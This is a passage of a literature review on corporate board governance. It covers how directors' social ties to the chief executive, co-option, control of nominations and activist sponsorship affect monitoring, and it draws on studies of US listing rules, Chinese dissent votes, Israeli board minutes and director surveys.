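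However, their data don't show that prior ties are harmless. Only about one director in six had such a tie in Fracassi and Tate's data, whereas nearly half of the directors in Coles and colleagues' data had joined under the current chief executive. That difference alone would make an effect of prior ties harder to detect. Different kinds of prior ties might also have opposite effects. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala, 2010) examined SEC enforcement actions from 2000 to 2006 and found that fraud was more likely where directors and the chief executive were connected through education or other non-business activities, and less likely where they had worked for the same employer. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), a summary of their own work, Khanna and colleagues say their estimates confirm some of these findings.

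Fraud is also an extreme outcome. Some directors who would never tolerate it might still approve a friend's pay rise or a doubtful acquisition.

### Friends on the audit committee

Khanna and colleagues found that only one of the usual safeguards they examined, an independent audit committee, helped to counteract the effect of appointment ties on fraud. It therefore matters whether formally independent members of these committees are friends of the chief executive. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014), almost 40% of about 2,000 US companies had an audit committee with social ties to the chief executive. On average, nearly half the members of those committees had such ties.

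The figures come from Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, who used data from 2004 to 2008, after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. They separated friendships, which they inferred from shared clubs, charities and leisure groups, from ties through schools and jobs. Where the committee had friendship ties to the chief executive:

- the company did more to manage its reported earnings, as measured by large accounting adjustments that involved no cash;
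- it bought less auditing;
- its auditors were less likely to warn that it might not survive;
- its auditors were less likely to report weaknesses in its internal controls, and tended to report them late.

The extra earnings management makes it unlikely that audit fees were lower and warnings fewer because the companies were healthier and needed less scrutiny. But prominent club members may still run different kinds of companies from other people. Fracassi and Tate used directors' deaths and retirements to deal with this problem, and Bruynseels and Cardinaels have no equivalent.

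Ties through schools and jobs had no significant effect on their own. Bruynseels and Cardinaels think that chief executives use these contacts for advice, and that this doesn't stop a committee member from objecting. Findings on these ties conflict more than those on friendship. Chidambaran and colleagues found less fraud where directors and chief executives had previously worked for the same employer, but Fracassi and Tate's results on company value held when they counted only ties from past jobs. Both could be true if former colleagues are good at noticing misconduct but trust each other's business judgment too readily, though no one has tested this directly.

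A chief executive can also influence an audit committee by helping to choose its members, even if they are not the executive's friends. *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) examines this influence at companies that had to correct their accounts.

### Friends of friends

A company could ask its directors to disclose their friendships with the chief executive, but directors may not know which friends they and the chief executive have in common. *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover* (Balsam, Kwack and Lee, 2017) compared direct connections with indirect ones, in which the chief executive and a formally independent director both know a third person.

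Indirect connections between directors and the chief executive were associated with higher pay for the chief executive, but direct connections were not. Balsam and colleagues suggest that directors with direct connections hold back on pay because those connections are visible and they fear public outrage, while indirect connections go unnoticed. Both kinds of connection were associated with fewer forced departures. Balsam and colleagues suggest that this is because people outside the company notice high pay more than a failure to dismiss the chief executive.

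The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that easily visible ties are less harmful for pay than hidden ones. But it needs different assumptions for pay and for dismissals. It also conflicts with Hwang and Kim's finding that pay was higher where more directors had something directly in common with the chief executive, though some of the ties they counted, such as a shared discipline, may be too ordinary to cause outrage.

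Indirect connections could also reflect how many people the chief executive knows, since someone with a large network will have friends of friends on almost any board. In *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2012) found that each additional connection to an executive or director outside the company raised a chief executive's pay by about $17,000 on average, and by more if the contact was important. They found that this premium was unrelated to several measures of how well the company was governed, and concluded that companies pay for useful contacts. If so, a chief executive with many friends of friends on the board might earn more without any favor from the directors.

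This is less of a problem for the result on dismissals, because a large network wouldn't obviously stop a strict board from dismissing someone. The simplest remedy, excluding everyone with an indirect connection, would rule out many of the people whom boards now choose. In Cai and colleagues' data on new directors, people who had only a colleague in common with a board member outnumbered those who had worked directly with one.

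### When ties help

Ties can also make a board more useful. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will tell a friendly board more, and so get better advice. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness*, a 2022 paper on ties among directors, cites Schmidt's 2015 research as evidence that ties between directors and the chief executive help information flow and improve the board's advice. It also cites Fracassi and Tate, Hwang and Kim, and Bruynseels and Cardinaels as evidence that the same ties weaken monitoring.

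These findings are compatible because the value of social ties depends on what the company needs from its directors. Ties are most likely to help when a decision is difficult, the chief executive's interests are close to the shareholders', and the directors know something useful. They are most likely to do harm when the chief executive wants something that shareholders should refuse and no one but the directors can refuse it. Acquisitions can be of either kind, so their average effect depends on the mix of companies and deals. Fracassi and Tate's average was negative mainly because of companies with weak shareholder rights.

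The benefit is smaller for an overseer whose only job is to approve or refuse. Such an overseer still needs information, but has less need for the trust that makes a chief executive willing to discuss unfinished plans.

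## Rule changes and directors nominated by shareholders

Companies mostly choose their own boards, so nearly all the findings on social ties and co-option have an endogeneity problem. The listing rules that followed the Enron scandal required some companies, but not others, to change their boards. Several researchers have compared the two groups before and after the rules changed. Others have studied directors nominated by shareholders rather than management.

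### Taking nominations away from the chief executive

In *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2019), Guo and Masulis examined whether boards respond more to poor performance once independent directors control the board or its nominations. They followed 1,231 companies listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq from 1996 to 2009, and sorted them by their board structure in 2001, before the exchanges proposed the new rules. A quarter of the companies lacked a majority of independent directors, and 69% lacked a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors.

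They matched companies that had to change with similar companies in the same industry that already complied. They compared how turnover-performance sensitivity changed in each group from 2005, when the last companies had to comply. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all boards alike, such as press attention after Enron. To decide which departures were forced, they searched news reports instead of relying only on the chief executive's age. They left out chief executives dismissed for misconduct, because those dismissals had little to do with performance.

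The table shows how often boards dismissed the chief executive when the company's stock return was in the bottom third.

| | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to create an independent majority | 3.5% | 8.5% | +5.0 points |
| Matched companies that already had one | 5.4% | 4.7% | −0.8 points |
| Had to create an independent nominating committee | 4.5% | 6.4% | +1.9 points |
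| Matched companies that already had one | 6.2% | 3.6% | −2.6 points |

Relative to the matched companies, the dismissal rate for poor performers rose by 5.8 points where the board had to change and by about 4.5 points where the nominating committee had to change. In the middle and top thirds of performance, the groups didn't differ significantly.

The regressions show the same pattern. Before the rules, a fall in a company's stock return from 23 percentage points above the market to 20 points below it raised the chance of dismissal by 1.5 points at companies without an independent majority. The increase was 2.4 points larger after the rules, once Guo and Masulis had subtracted the change at the matched companies. At companies without an independent nominating committee, the increase was 1.7 points before the rules and about 2 points larger afterwards. These changes are big because boards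 dismissed only about 2% of chief executives in an average year.

The evidence on nominating committees is a little weaker than the 4.5 points suggest. More than half of that figure comes from the matched companies, which already complied and became slower to dismiss poor performers. Guo and Masulis think the financial crisis may have made boards more cautious in general. If it affected the matched companies more than the companies that had to change, the estimate is too high. Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and the companies that had to change were on average smaller, with more volatile share prices.

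However, companies that had to reform their audit or compensation committees went through the same scandals, legislation and crisis, and they showed no significant change in how they dismissed chief executives. A general shift in attitudes towards chief executives should have affected them too.

### Independent directors or independent nominations?

Of the companies without an independent majority, 95% also lacked an independent nominating committee, so earlier studies of independent boards may have partly measured the effect of the committee. Guo and Masulis separated the two effects by looking only at the 925 companies that already had an independent majority in 2001. Of these, 61% had to reform the nominating committee. When they did, dismissals of chief executives became significantly more sensitive to stock returns than at the companies that didn't have to.

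Only 15 companies had an independent committee without an independent board, too few for the opposite test. Guo and Masulis instead put both changes into the same regression and found that an independent majority still had its own effect, mainly at companies whose boards had been furthest from a majority.

In the same study, 68% of the companies with non-independent nominating committees had allowed the chief executive to sit on the committee. Before the rules, these chief executives' dismissals were less sensitive to performance than at companies where the committee included only other managers or gray directors. After the rules removed the chief executive from the committee, sensitivity to stock returns rose by more than at the other companies. Sensitivity to accounting profits also rose by more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

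Evidence from the rule changes comes much closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the directors than a count of independent seats does. It also has an advantage over nomination records, because the rules removed the chief executive from the nominating committee whether or not the board wanted that.

Guo and Masulis give two reasons why the nominating committee might matter, and their data can't separate them. The first is that when the chief executive is off the committee, fewer friends who pass the formal tests of independence get onto the board. The second is that sitting directors have less reason to fear that objecting will lose them their renomination. The first effect would take years, because seats open gradually, but the second could affect directors immediately, including those the chief executive picked. If most of the effect comes from renomination, control over whether a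 director stays matters more than who first proposed the director.

### How this fits with co-option

These results seem to contradict those of Coles and colleagues, whose test based on the same rules suggested that co-opted directors weaken monitoring. Guo and Masulis found that monitoring improved even though the rules brought in co-opted directors.

The two findings are compatible if it matters whom the new directors replaced. Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, tracked the companies that had to create an independent majority. From 2001 to 2004, the average share of independent directors at these companies rose from 36% to 56%, while board size barely changed. The share of gray directors, such as suppliers, former employees or the company's lawyers, fell from 33% to 20%, and the share of employees fell from 32% to 25%. So the typical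 new independent director replaced a gray director. An independent director appointed under the chief executive could easily be stricter than a gray director and still be more lenient than an independent director who joined before the chief executive took office.

Evidence on pay from the same reforms is less encouraging. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan, whose work Guo and Masulis summarize, found that more independent boards had no effect on chief executives' total pay, and that companies forced to adopt an independent compensation committee paid more. The higher pay isn't necessarily a sign of leniency, since a chief executive who is easier to dismiss may reasonably demand more money. Still, these findings don't support the expectation that formal independence would bring pay down.

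### Whether outside directors can find out enough

Stricter monitoring isn't necessarily good for the company, since a poorly informed board may dismiss the wrong person or block the wrong project. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the reforms to test whether adding outside directors improved performance. It improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company, but worsened it where information was hard to get.

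In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues used data on stock analysts to estimate how hard it is for outside directors to understand a company. If few analysts cover a company, or their earnings forecasts are inaccurate or far apart, an outside director will probably find it hard to understand too. They then compared companies that had a fully independent audit committee in 2000 with those that didn't, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forced to change. The second group increased its share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the first.

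In the draft, adding outside directors had no clear effect on profits or market value on average, because the gains and losses canceled out. The estimates for a 10-point increase in their share, which is one seat on a board of ten, were:

| | Low information cost | High information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +2.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Market value relative to assets | +19% | −31% |

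One seat seems unlikely to change a company's value by a fifth or a third. The comparison assumes that failing to comply in 2000 affected later performance only through the board's composition. But companies that needed new audit committees may have needed other costly changes, and those changes may have been hardest at companies that few analysts follow. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, particularly because it matches Adams and Ferreira's model, in which even an independent director is of little use without information about the company.

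This design tests only formal independence. Duchin and colleagues compare boards with more and fewer outsiders, and chief executives may have helped choose many of the outsiders in both groups. The design also measures performance, which depends on directors' advice as well as their monitoring.

### Allies among the other executives

A chief executive who loses control of the board might try to limit what it can learn. Directors get most of their information from management, and a senior executive who disagrees with the chief executive can tell them so. Kim and Lu therefore measured the share of the four highest-paid executives below the chief executive who had reached that position during the chief executive's tenure.

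Before the reforms, this share rose at about the same pace at companies with and without independent majorities. From 2002 it rose faster at the companies that had to change their boards. Kim and Lu estimate that the rule added 0.089 to an average share of 0.38, or about one extra appointee for every three companies. The chief executives also had more prior ties to the people they appointed, through past jobs, schools and clubs. Few of the executives who dropped out of the top four were fired. Of the 455 who dropped out, 327 were still at the company in 2004, and many had been overtaken by someone the chief executive had promoted or hired.

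Kim and Lu ran a good check on whether the board rule caused the change. Controlled companies are exempt from the rule but not from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so if the Act or the general mood had caused the change, it should also have appeared at controlled companies without independent majorities. The estimate for those companies was almost exactly zero.

Chief executives brought in more allies as executives only at companies where their social ties to the independent directors hadn't increased between 2001 and 2004. Kim and Lu conclude that the two kinds of ally are substitutes, and that chief executives who couldn't get friendlier directors brought in friendlier managers instead.

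That is plausible, but nobody observed the motive. Companies weren't randomly assigned to have more or fewer social ties, and there is only weak evidence that the rule increased ties to directors. Some chief executives may also have wanted a closer team for good reasons. Where outsiders found it hard to learn about the company, chief executives who had to change their boards and brought in more of their own executives had better results, but there was no such benefit where learning about the company was easy. So a tighter inner circle may sometimes have protected a well-run company from a board that didn't understand it.

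Kim and Lu don't isolate the effect of who chose the directors either. They show that a rule about one group of overseers can change the people around them. Guo and Masulis's results suggest that boards became stricter despite this. Kim and Lu also found, in regressions they didn't report in full, that dismissals became more sensitive to performance at the affected companies.

### What investors lose when a director dies

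Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied share price reactions to directors' sudden deaths instead of to a rule change. A fatal heart attack or plane crash is unrelated to the company's performance, so the reaction should show what investors thought the director was worth. An early draft (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008) describes searching thousands of news articles for directors who had died, and excluding deaths from cancer, surgery or long illness, which investors might have expected.

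The published study covers 229 sudden deaths from 1994 to 2007, including those of 108 independent directors. According to HKUST (2011), a university's summary of the research, share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died, or about $35 million for an average-sized company. The fall was larger when the director chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the seat that gave independent directors their majority. It was smaller the longer the director had served.

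For directors appointed under the current chief executive, the reaction was 1.8 percentage points less negative. That is more than twice the average fall of 0.85%, so investors may have seen little value in these directors' independence. In Coles and colleagues' data, about half of independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. If the same was true here, the average fall would be about 1.75% for directors appointed before the chief executive, with almost no change for those appointed later. This calculation is rough because the 1.8 points come from a regression that also allows for other factors, such as how long the director had served.

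The likely replacement helps to explain the gap. Any successor joins under the chief executive and is therefore co-opted, so a death increases the number of co-opted directors only when the director who died predates the chief executive. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring what investors think a board loses when a co-opted director replaces one who predates the chief executive.

The dates when the dead directors joined their boards weren't random, even though their deaths were. A board with many co-opted directors usually has a long-serving chief executive, and investors may value any director less at such a company. The dates also don't show who proposed each director. Share prices, like the voting records, measure what investors believe about directors, and investors may simply believe that independent ones are better.

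To separate the effect of independence from that of talent, Nguyen and Nielsen looked at about 30 directors who had been independent on one board and not on another. In the passages quoted in *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a blog post about the study, they estimate that an independent director's death lowers a company's value by about 5%, after allowing for differences between individuals. The idea is very good, because a person has the same abilities on every board. But 30 people are too few for a reliable figure, and the death of one part-time director can hardly cost a typical company 5% of its value.

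### Directors nominated by activist shareholders

The directors discussed so far all joined boards through the usual process, in which management often has some say. An activist shareholder, usually a hedge fund, buys a stake in a company, demands changes, and sometimes gets board seats for its own candidates. These directors owe their seats to a shareholder that openly criticizes management.

Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2023), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors*, studied 3,259 activist campaigns from 2004 to 2016, which put 1,623 activist directors on boards. After these appointments, companies replaced their chief executives more often. They also sold more businesses, made fewer acquisitions, invested less, borrowed more and paid more to shareholders. In an earlier version, *Activist directors* (2014), they also found that chief executives' pay fell.

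This is roughly the opposite of what the studies of co-opted boards and social ties found, as one would expect if directors serve whoever put them on the board. But activists choose their targets and tend to win seats at companies with weak stock returns or low payouts. Those companies might have changed their chief executives anyway. The activist fund also keeps its shares and can go on threatening the directors whether or not its candidate is on the board.

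The 2014 version partly addresses this by comparing campaigns in which activists won seats with campaigns in which they didn't. Most of the changes were larger where they won seats. Both groups had an activist shareholder, so the seat itself may have mattered. But activists might win seats where other shareholders already agree with them, and those companies are the most likely to change.

*Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism* (2016), by the same researchers, found that sitting directors were almost twice as likely to leave after an activist campaign. Some of the effect credited to the new directors may therefore come from the departure of the old ones, or from fear among those who stayed.

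More departures also don't prove better monitoring, since Gow and colleagues report how often chief executives leave and not turnover-performance sensitivity.

Hedge funds typically demand higher payouts, more debt and less investment, which other shareholders or employees may not want. Activist directors may be as loyal to the fund that nominated them as a chief executive's friends are to the chief executive. If so, the evidence supports the idea that a director's sponsor matters, but not that a director with a different sponsor is neutral. As with the chief executive's candidates, it is unclear whether these directors feel obliged to the fund or agreed with it from the start, since a fund is unlikely to nominate someone who opposes its plans.

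### When the owner picks the independent directors

At a controlled company, independent directors mostly need to protect the other shareholders from the controlling owner, who may have enough votes to elect all of those directors. *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* (2018) describes their main job as vetting deals in which the owner has a conflict of interest, and preventing the owner from moving the company's wealth elsewhere. If the owner wants the company to buy a relative's business, for example, the independent directors decide whether the price is fair.

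Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that directors can't be relied on to protect anyone but the owner when the owner can appoint and remove them, because they have reasons to go along with the owner and little reason to protect others. Formal independence doesn't help, because the owner still has the votes to choose and remove them. The same problem arises when a founder has voting control, as at some AI companies.

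Bebchuk and Hamdani propose that public investors elect some of the independent directors, or at least have substantial influence over whether they are elected or kept on. These "enhanced-independence" directors would play a key part in vetting decisions where the owner's interests conflict with those of other investors. The owner could still choose the rest of the board and run the business. Bebchuk and Hamdani helped to reform Israeli company law along these lines. Strampelli (2021) finds their case persuasive and extends it using other countries' rules, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on it in work on conflicts between controlling shareholders and other investors.

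The argument is based on incentives, and its effect hasn't been measured as it has in the studies of listing rules. Guo and Masulis's results offer some indirect support, since they suggest that control over nominations matters even when directors are formally independent. But most of the companies they studied have no controlling owner, and taking a chief executive off a committee is a smaller change than giving other investors a vote that the owner can't override.

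Public investors are probably better sponsors than a single hedge fund, because a director who answers to many investors doesn't have to serve the agenda of any one of them. But public investors may also pay less attention. If a few large institutions decide the vote, the directors could become loyal to those institutions, some of which may want to do business with the owner.

An owner can also reward directors in ways that a vote doesn't control. Lin (2021) found that controlling shareholders later gave formally independent directors senior positions and board seats at other companies those shareholders controlled. How much an owner can offer depends on how many companies the owner controls and how far the decisions rest with one person. Even a director who feels no gratitude for the current seat may hope for another. Giving investors the power to keep or remove such a director protects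 the director from being punished for refusing the owner, but it doesn't stop the owner from rewarding the director for agreeing.

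## Recorded votes, minutes, surveys and experiments

It is hard to tell from a company's results why its directors go along with an owner or chief executive, because dismissals, pay and share prices reflect decisions by whole boards and investors. A smaller group of researchers has studied individual directors, using voting records from China, board minutes from Israel, questionnaires and an experiment.

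Their work helps to separate four explanations for a director's loyalty:

- Gratitude: the director feels indebted to whoever provided the seat. The loyalty should weaken when that person leaves.
- Similarity: the director has the same background as the chief executive and sees things the same way. Who made the appointment shouldn't matter.
- Fear of exclusion: other directors shun people who make trouble. This should restrain everyone on the board, including directors the chief executive never wanted.
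- Career interest: the director wants to keep the seat or win others. The effect should depend on who controls those seats.

### How often directors vote no

American companies don't publish how their directors vote, but Chinese listed companies have had to disclose dissenting votes by independent directors since 2004. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected these votes up to 2012 and found 859 proposals on which at least one independent director had voted against or abstained. They count abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of yes votes to pass.

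Independent directors on Chinese boards dissented at an estimated 0.6% of meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once in the nine years. The dissenter was usually alone, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. Independent directors typically hold only about a third of the seats, so they could seldom have won.

The disclosure rule may lower these figures. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Khanna and Ma, 2013) suggests that Chinese boards try harder to settle disagreements before a vote because they would have to disclose any dissent. Management may also drop a proposal that it expects directors to oppose.

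Minutes show more of what happens before a vote. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read a year of minutes from each of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. In an earlier draft, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) report that boards voted fully against management in 0.9% of cases and partly against it in another 1.5%.

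Government ministers, not the chief executives, appointed these directors, and the law barred the chief executive from sitting on the board. In practice, reappointment didn't depend on the director's performance or the company's. Yet the boards almost never voted no. A low rate of dissent alone therefore doesn't show that directors are loyal to a chief executive who picked them. To show that, researchers have to compare directors chosen by different people, or the same directors at different times.

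The Israeli boards were less passive than their votes suggest. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and took some initiative, such as revising a proposal, on 8.1%. At 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or didn't fully back the chief executive.

Two of the boards thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded a new budget with deep cuts. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive replied that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. The voting figures count only the first case as disagreement, although both boards had the same objection.

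Some important decisions never reached a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. Two meetings later, the directors approved the legal papers. When boards did decide, management had given them more than one option only about 1% of the time.

The minutes also show how studies can undercount dismissals. Four of the 11 companies had replaced or were replacing their chief executive, and at least two departures that might have looked voluntary were not. In one case, several directors told the chief executive that the board wanted someone else. The chief executive found a good job elsewhere, and the company announced a voluntary move and gave its thanks. A researcher relying on news reports would have recorded no dismissal.

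### After the appointing chair leaves

*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on gratitude. It covers Chinese companies, where the board chair is usually more powerful than the chief executive. Independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who appointed them had left the board.

Ma and Khanna interpret this as the end of an exchange in which the director supports the chair in return for the seat. The result fits the findings on co-option. Their measure is closer to the question than a joining date, because they compare directors by whether the person who appointed them is still there.

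But a chair's departure changes more than a director's obligations to the chair. A chair might leave because the company is in trouble, which would give directors more to object to. A new chair might also bring in plans that the old chair's appointees dislike. Ma and Khanna controlled for characteristics of the company and the board, which helps with the first problem more than the second. The Communist Party also regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies to other boards, and those departures may have little to do with how the company is doing. However, a chair who has moved may still be able to help a director's career.

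Ma and Khanna's other main result, reported in a 2013 draft, is that 27% of dissent came within the 60 days before either the director or the chair left. That period makes up 4% of the average director's tenure, so directors dissented about nine times as often during it as they did, per day, in the rest of their tenure.

Self-interest seems to explain the surge at the end better than gratitude does. A director who feels indebted for the seat should feel about as indebted in the last two months as in the months before. But in those last two months, the director has little left to gain from the chair's goodwill or to fear from the chair's anger.

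Disputes may also cause departures. A director who objects to the accounts may vote no and then resign over the same issue. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* studied a Chinese law that greatly increased the penalties for failing to detect misreported accounts, and found that dissent over financial reporting often came before a resignation. In those cases, the dispute would explain both the vote and the exit, and the approaching exit wouldn't have freed the director to speak.

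Ma and Khanna found that even when directors dissented, they usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticized management openly.

### Comparing directors who voted on the same proposal

Boards that see a lot of dissent may simply receive worse proposals. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared independent directors who voted differently on the same proposal at the same meeting, so differences between companies, boards or proposals cannot explain why their votes differed. Their study deals with endogeneity better than almost any other study of boards.

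The data cover 721 such proposals and 2,623 individual votes, of which 34.1% were dissenting. The regression estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of dissent. A 34.1% chance equals odds of 0.341 / 0.659 = 0.517. Being in a first term multiplies the odds by 0.79, which gives 0.41, or a chance of about 29%. The table applies the same calculation to other characteristics.

| Characteristic of the director | Effect on the odds of dissent | Chance of dissent, starting from 34% |
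|---|---|---|
| In a first term instead of a second | × 0.79 | 29% |
| Social tie to the chair, chief executive or ultimate owner | × 0.70 | 27% |
| Ten years older | × 0.88 | 31% |
| Chief executive or chair of another company | × 0.34 | 15% |
| Lawyer | × 1.85 | 49% |
| Accountant | × 2.29 | 54% |

(The last three rows compare directors with those in a mixed group of other occupations, such as consultants, engineers and retirees.)

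The comparison between first and second terms is the most relevant to who controls the seat. Chinese independent directors serve three-year terms and can serve no more than two at a company, so only those in their first term can hope for reappointment. Directors who dissented were reappointed less often (44.6%) than those who didn't (55.6%).

Guo and Masulis suggested that fear of losing renomination might explain why boards became stricter once independent directors controlled nominations. The Chinese votes support that explanation. The difference between first-term and second-term directors remained when Jiang and colleagues accounted for directors' experience in the industry, which is some evidence against the alternative explanation that second-term directors know the company better.

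Their regression doesn't address another possible explanation. By a director's second term, the chair who appointed them is more likely to have left. Part of the difference between terms could therefore be the same effect that Ma and Khanna found, and gratitude might explain some of it.

A comparison of split votes also can't explain why most boards never split. When Jiang and colleagues compared boards that had dissent with similar boards that had none, first-term directors were, if anything, slightly more likely to dissent. They think management avoids bringing dubious proposals to directors who have nothing to lose. Directors who objected in their first term were also less likely to get a second term, which would leave the second-term group more agreeable. Either explanation is plausible, but the effect of a director's term on dissent is much less certain in general than within a divided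 board.

There is also evidence that directors are more lenient toward managers who resemble them. Directors with a social tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared birthplace, school or employer, were less likely to dissent than colleagues without one. Directors who run other companies were also less likely to dissent than other directors, by a larger margin, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to natural sympathy with management. If they are right, a board of retired chief executives might be lenient even if its members owed no one a favor.

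Career interest made some directors more willing to dissent. Those with more press coverage or more board seats elsewhere dissented more often. Age mattered only among directors who had a reputation. For directors with press coverage, being ten years older cut the chance of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that younger, well-known directors dissent to protect a reputation they expect to use for years.

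### What a dissenting vote costs

Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with other independent directors on the same boards. Dissenters were more likely to leave before their terms ended (10.7% against 7.1%), though the difference was significant only among younger and less prominent directors. Over the next three years, however, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than the other independent directors did, about 9% of the number of seats a typical director held.

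Ma and Khanna reached the more pessimistic conclusion in their 2013 draft that dissent made a director significantly more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether. They estimate that this cost more than 10% of the director's annual income.

The two findings can both be right. An average gain of 0.15 seats could result from a few directors gaining several seats while others never served again. The studies may also have counted different events. Jiang and colleagues say Ma and Khanna's data come from the joint opinions that independent directors issue, which, unlike votes, aren't binding. Ma and Khanna say their data show how individual directors behave. On either account, a director who objects risks a seat now, and any reward comes later from someone else.

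Chinese directors also have a reason to dissent that is unrelated to their next board seat, because dissent may protect them from regulators' penalties. When regulators punished a company, they also penalized 43.9% of its independent directors. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting cut a director's risk to about 31%, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a more recent study of Chinese votes, found that directors were more likely to vote against management after seeing someone in their board network penalized for negligence, and that the effect was long-lasting. American regulators rarely pursue outside directors, so this pressure is probably weaker in the United States.

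A losing vote can still have consequences, because the company must disclose it. Jiang and colleagues estimate that share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market around the announcement of a dissenting vote, while Ma and Khanna estimate a fall of 0.97%. Press coverage rose sharply, banks lent the company less, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. Most of a Chinese dissenter's power therefore comes from people outside the boardroom who learn of the objection and can act on it, and a director who objected in private, with the same one vote out of nine, would have achieved much less.

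### Similarity, exclusion and flattery

Voting records can't show what directors feel or how they treat each other, so sociologists survey them. James Westphal and a few collaborators did most of this research, studying large American companies. Agreement between their studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated teams would be.

Westphal and Zajac (1995) found in *Who Shall Govern?* that new directors tended to resemble the chief executive demographically when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to resemble the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Chief executives who resembled their boards more closely also had more generous pay contracts.

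The first two results show that both sides pick people like themselves when they can, and perhaps find such people easier to trust. A chief executive could therefore get a friendly board by choosing similar directors, without demanding loyalty from anyone. The pay result is harder to interpret because a powerful chief executive can obtain similar directors and higher pay separately, as in the bargaining models. Directors whom a powerful chief executive wanted on the board may also be grateful as well as similar, and this design can't separate the effects of gratitude and similarity.

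Similarity to the chief executive also doesn't guarantee a director's sympathy. In *Defections from the Inner Circle*, Westphal and Zajac argue that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards normally protect a fellow chief executive from tighter control, but may support it once their own boards have imposed it on them. In their account, the sympathy lasts only as long as chief executives expect the same protection from each other.

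Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied fear of exclusion in *Keeping Directors In Line*. They examined directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management. Other directors informally punished them by keeping them at a distance, which Westphal and Khanna call social distancing. Directors treated this way were less likely to take part in such changes again.

A director found by a search firm or appointed by a minister can still dislike being ignored by the rest of the board. Exclusion could help to explain why dissent is so rare even where the chief executive has no say over appointments. But it can't easily explain why co-opted directors are more lenient than their colleagues, unless they care more about what the chief executive's circle thinks of them.

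An obvious weakness of the evidence is that people who are difficult to work with may both push for changes that others resist and get fewer friendly phone calls, without either causing the other. Directors who feel badly treated may also remember more slights. The finding that the treatment changed what directors did later is more useful than the reports of the treatment, because a naturally combative person would presumably have kept pushing for changes.

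Directors who please their colleagues can also be rewarded. Westphal and Stern (2007), in *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, surveyed 760 outside directors about their behavior on boards, then tracked who received further appointments over the next two years. They looked at appointments to boards where a fellow director could help because he or she was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. They controlled for friendship, management experience and social status, among other things.

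Directors won more of these seats if they ingratiated themselves with their colleagues or gave chief executives advice and information. Having served on the board of a high-performing company made little or no difference, according to Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence*. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less from the same behavior and were penalized more for breaking the board's norms. Those norms include deferring to the chief executive's judgment, Westphal told Stanford Social Innovation Review in *Butter Your Way to the Top*. Stern and Westphal later found that subtle forms of flattery and agreement helped corporate leaders win seats at other companies, according to Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010).

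This is fairly good evidence for career interest. Westphal and Stern measured the behavior before the appointments, so later success can't have influenced how directors described themselves. Charming people may still get more offers for reasons unrelated to leniency, but practitioners seem to know the pattern. A participant in a workshop described in Columbia Business School's *Rethinking the Boardroom* said that the first board seat is the hardest to get and "you don’t get it by being a pitbull".

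Jiang and colleagues' finding that dissenters gained seats need not contradict Westphal and Stern, because the two studies counted different seats. Westphal and Stern counted only seats where a colleague could recommend the director, while Jiang and colleagues counted independent directorships at all other public companies. Other companies' executives also hold only about 14% of independent seats in China, compared with about half in the United States, according to Jiang and colleagues. American directors are therefore more likely to need the approval of people who might one day want lenient directors themselves. Directors who want another seat have a reason to please whoever controls it, and that person may want either a tough director or a lenient one.

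Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, found evidence more favorable to friendship. Chief executives with friends among the outside directors sought their advice more often, which could make the board more involved and improve the company's performance. This fits Adams and Ferreira's model.

The result deserves some weight because Westphal also produced much of the evidence that social life in boardrooms discourages control. But the result concerns advice, not monitoring. People may also describe a conversation with a friend as advice when they would call the same conversation with a stranger an interrogation.

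### Friendship and disclosure in an experiment

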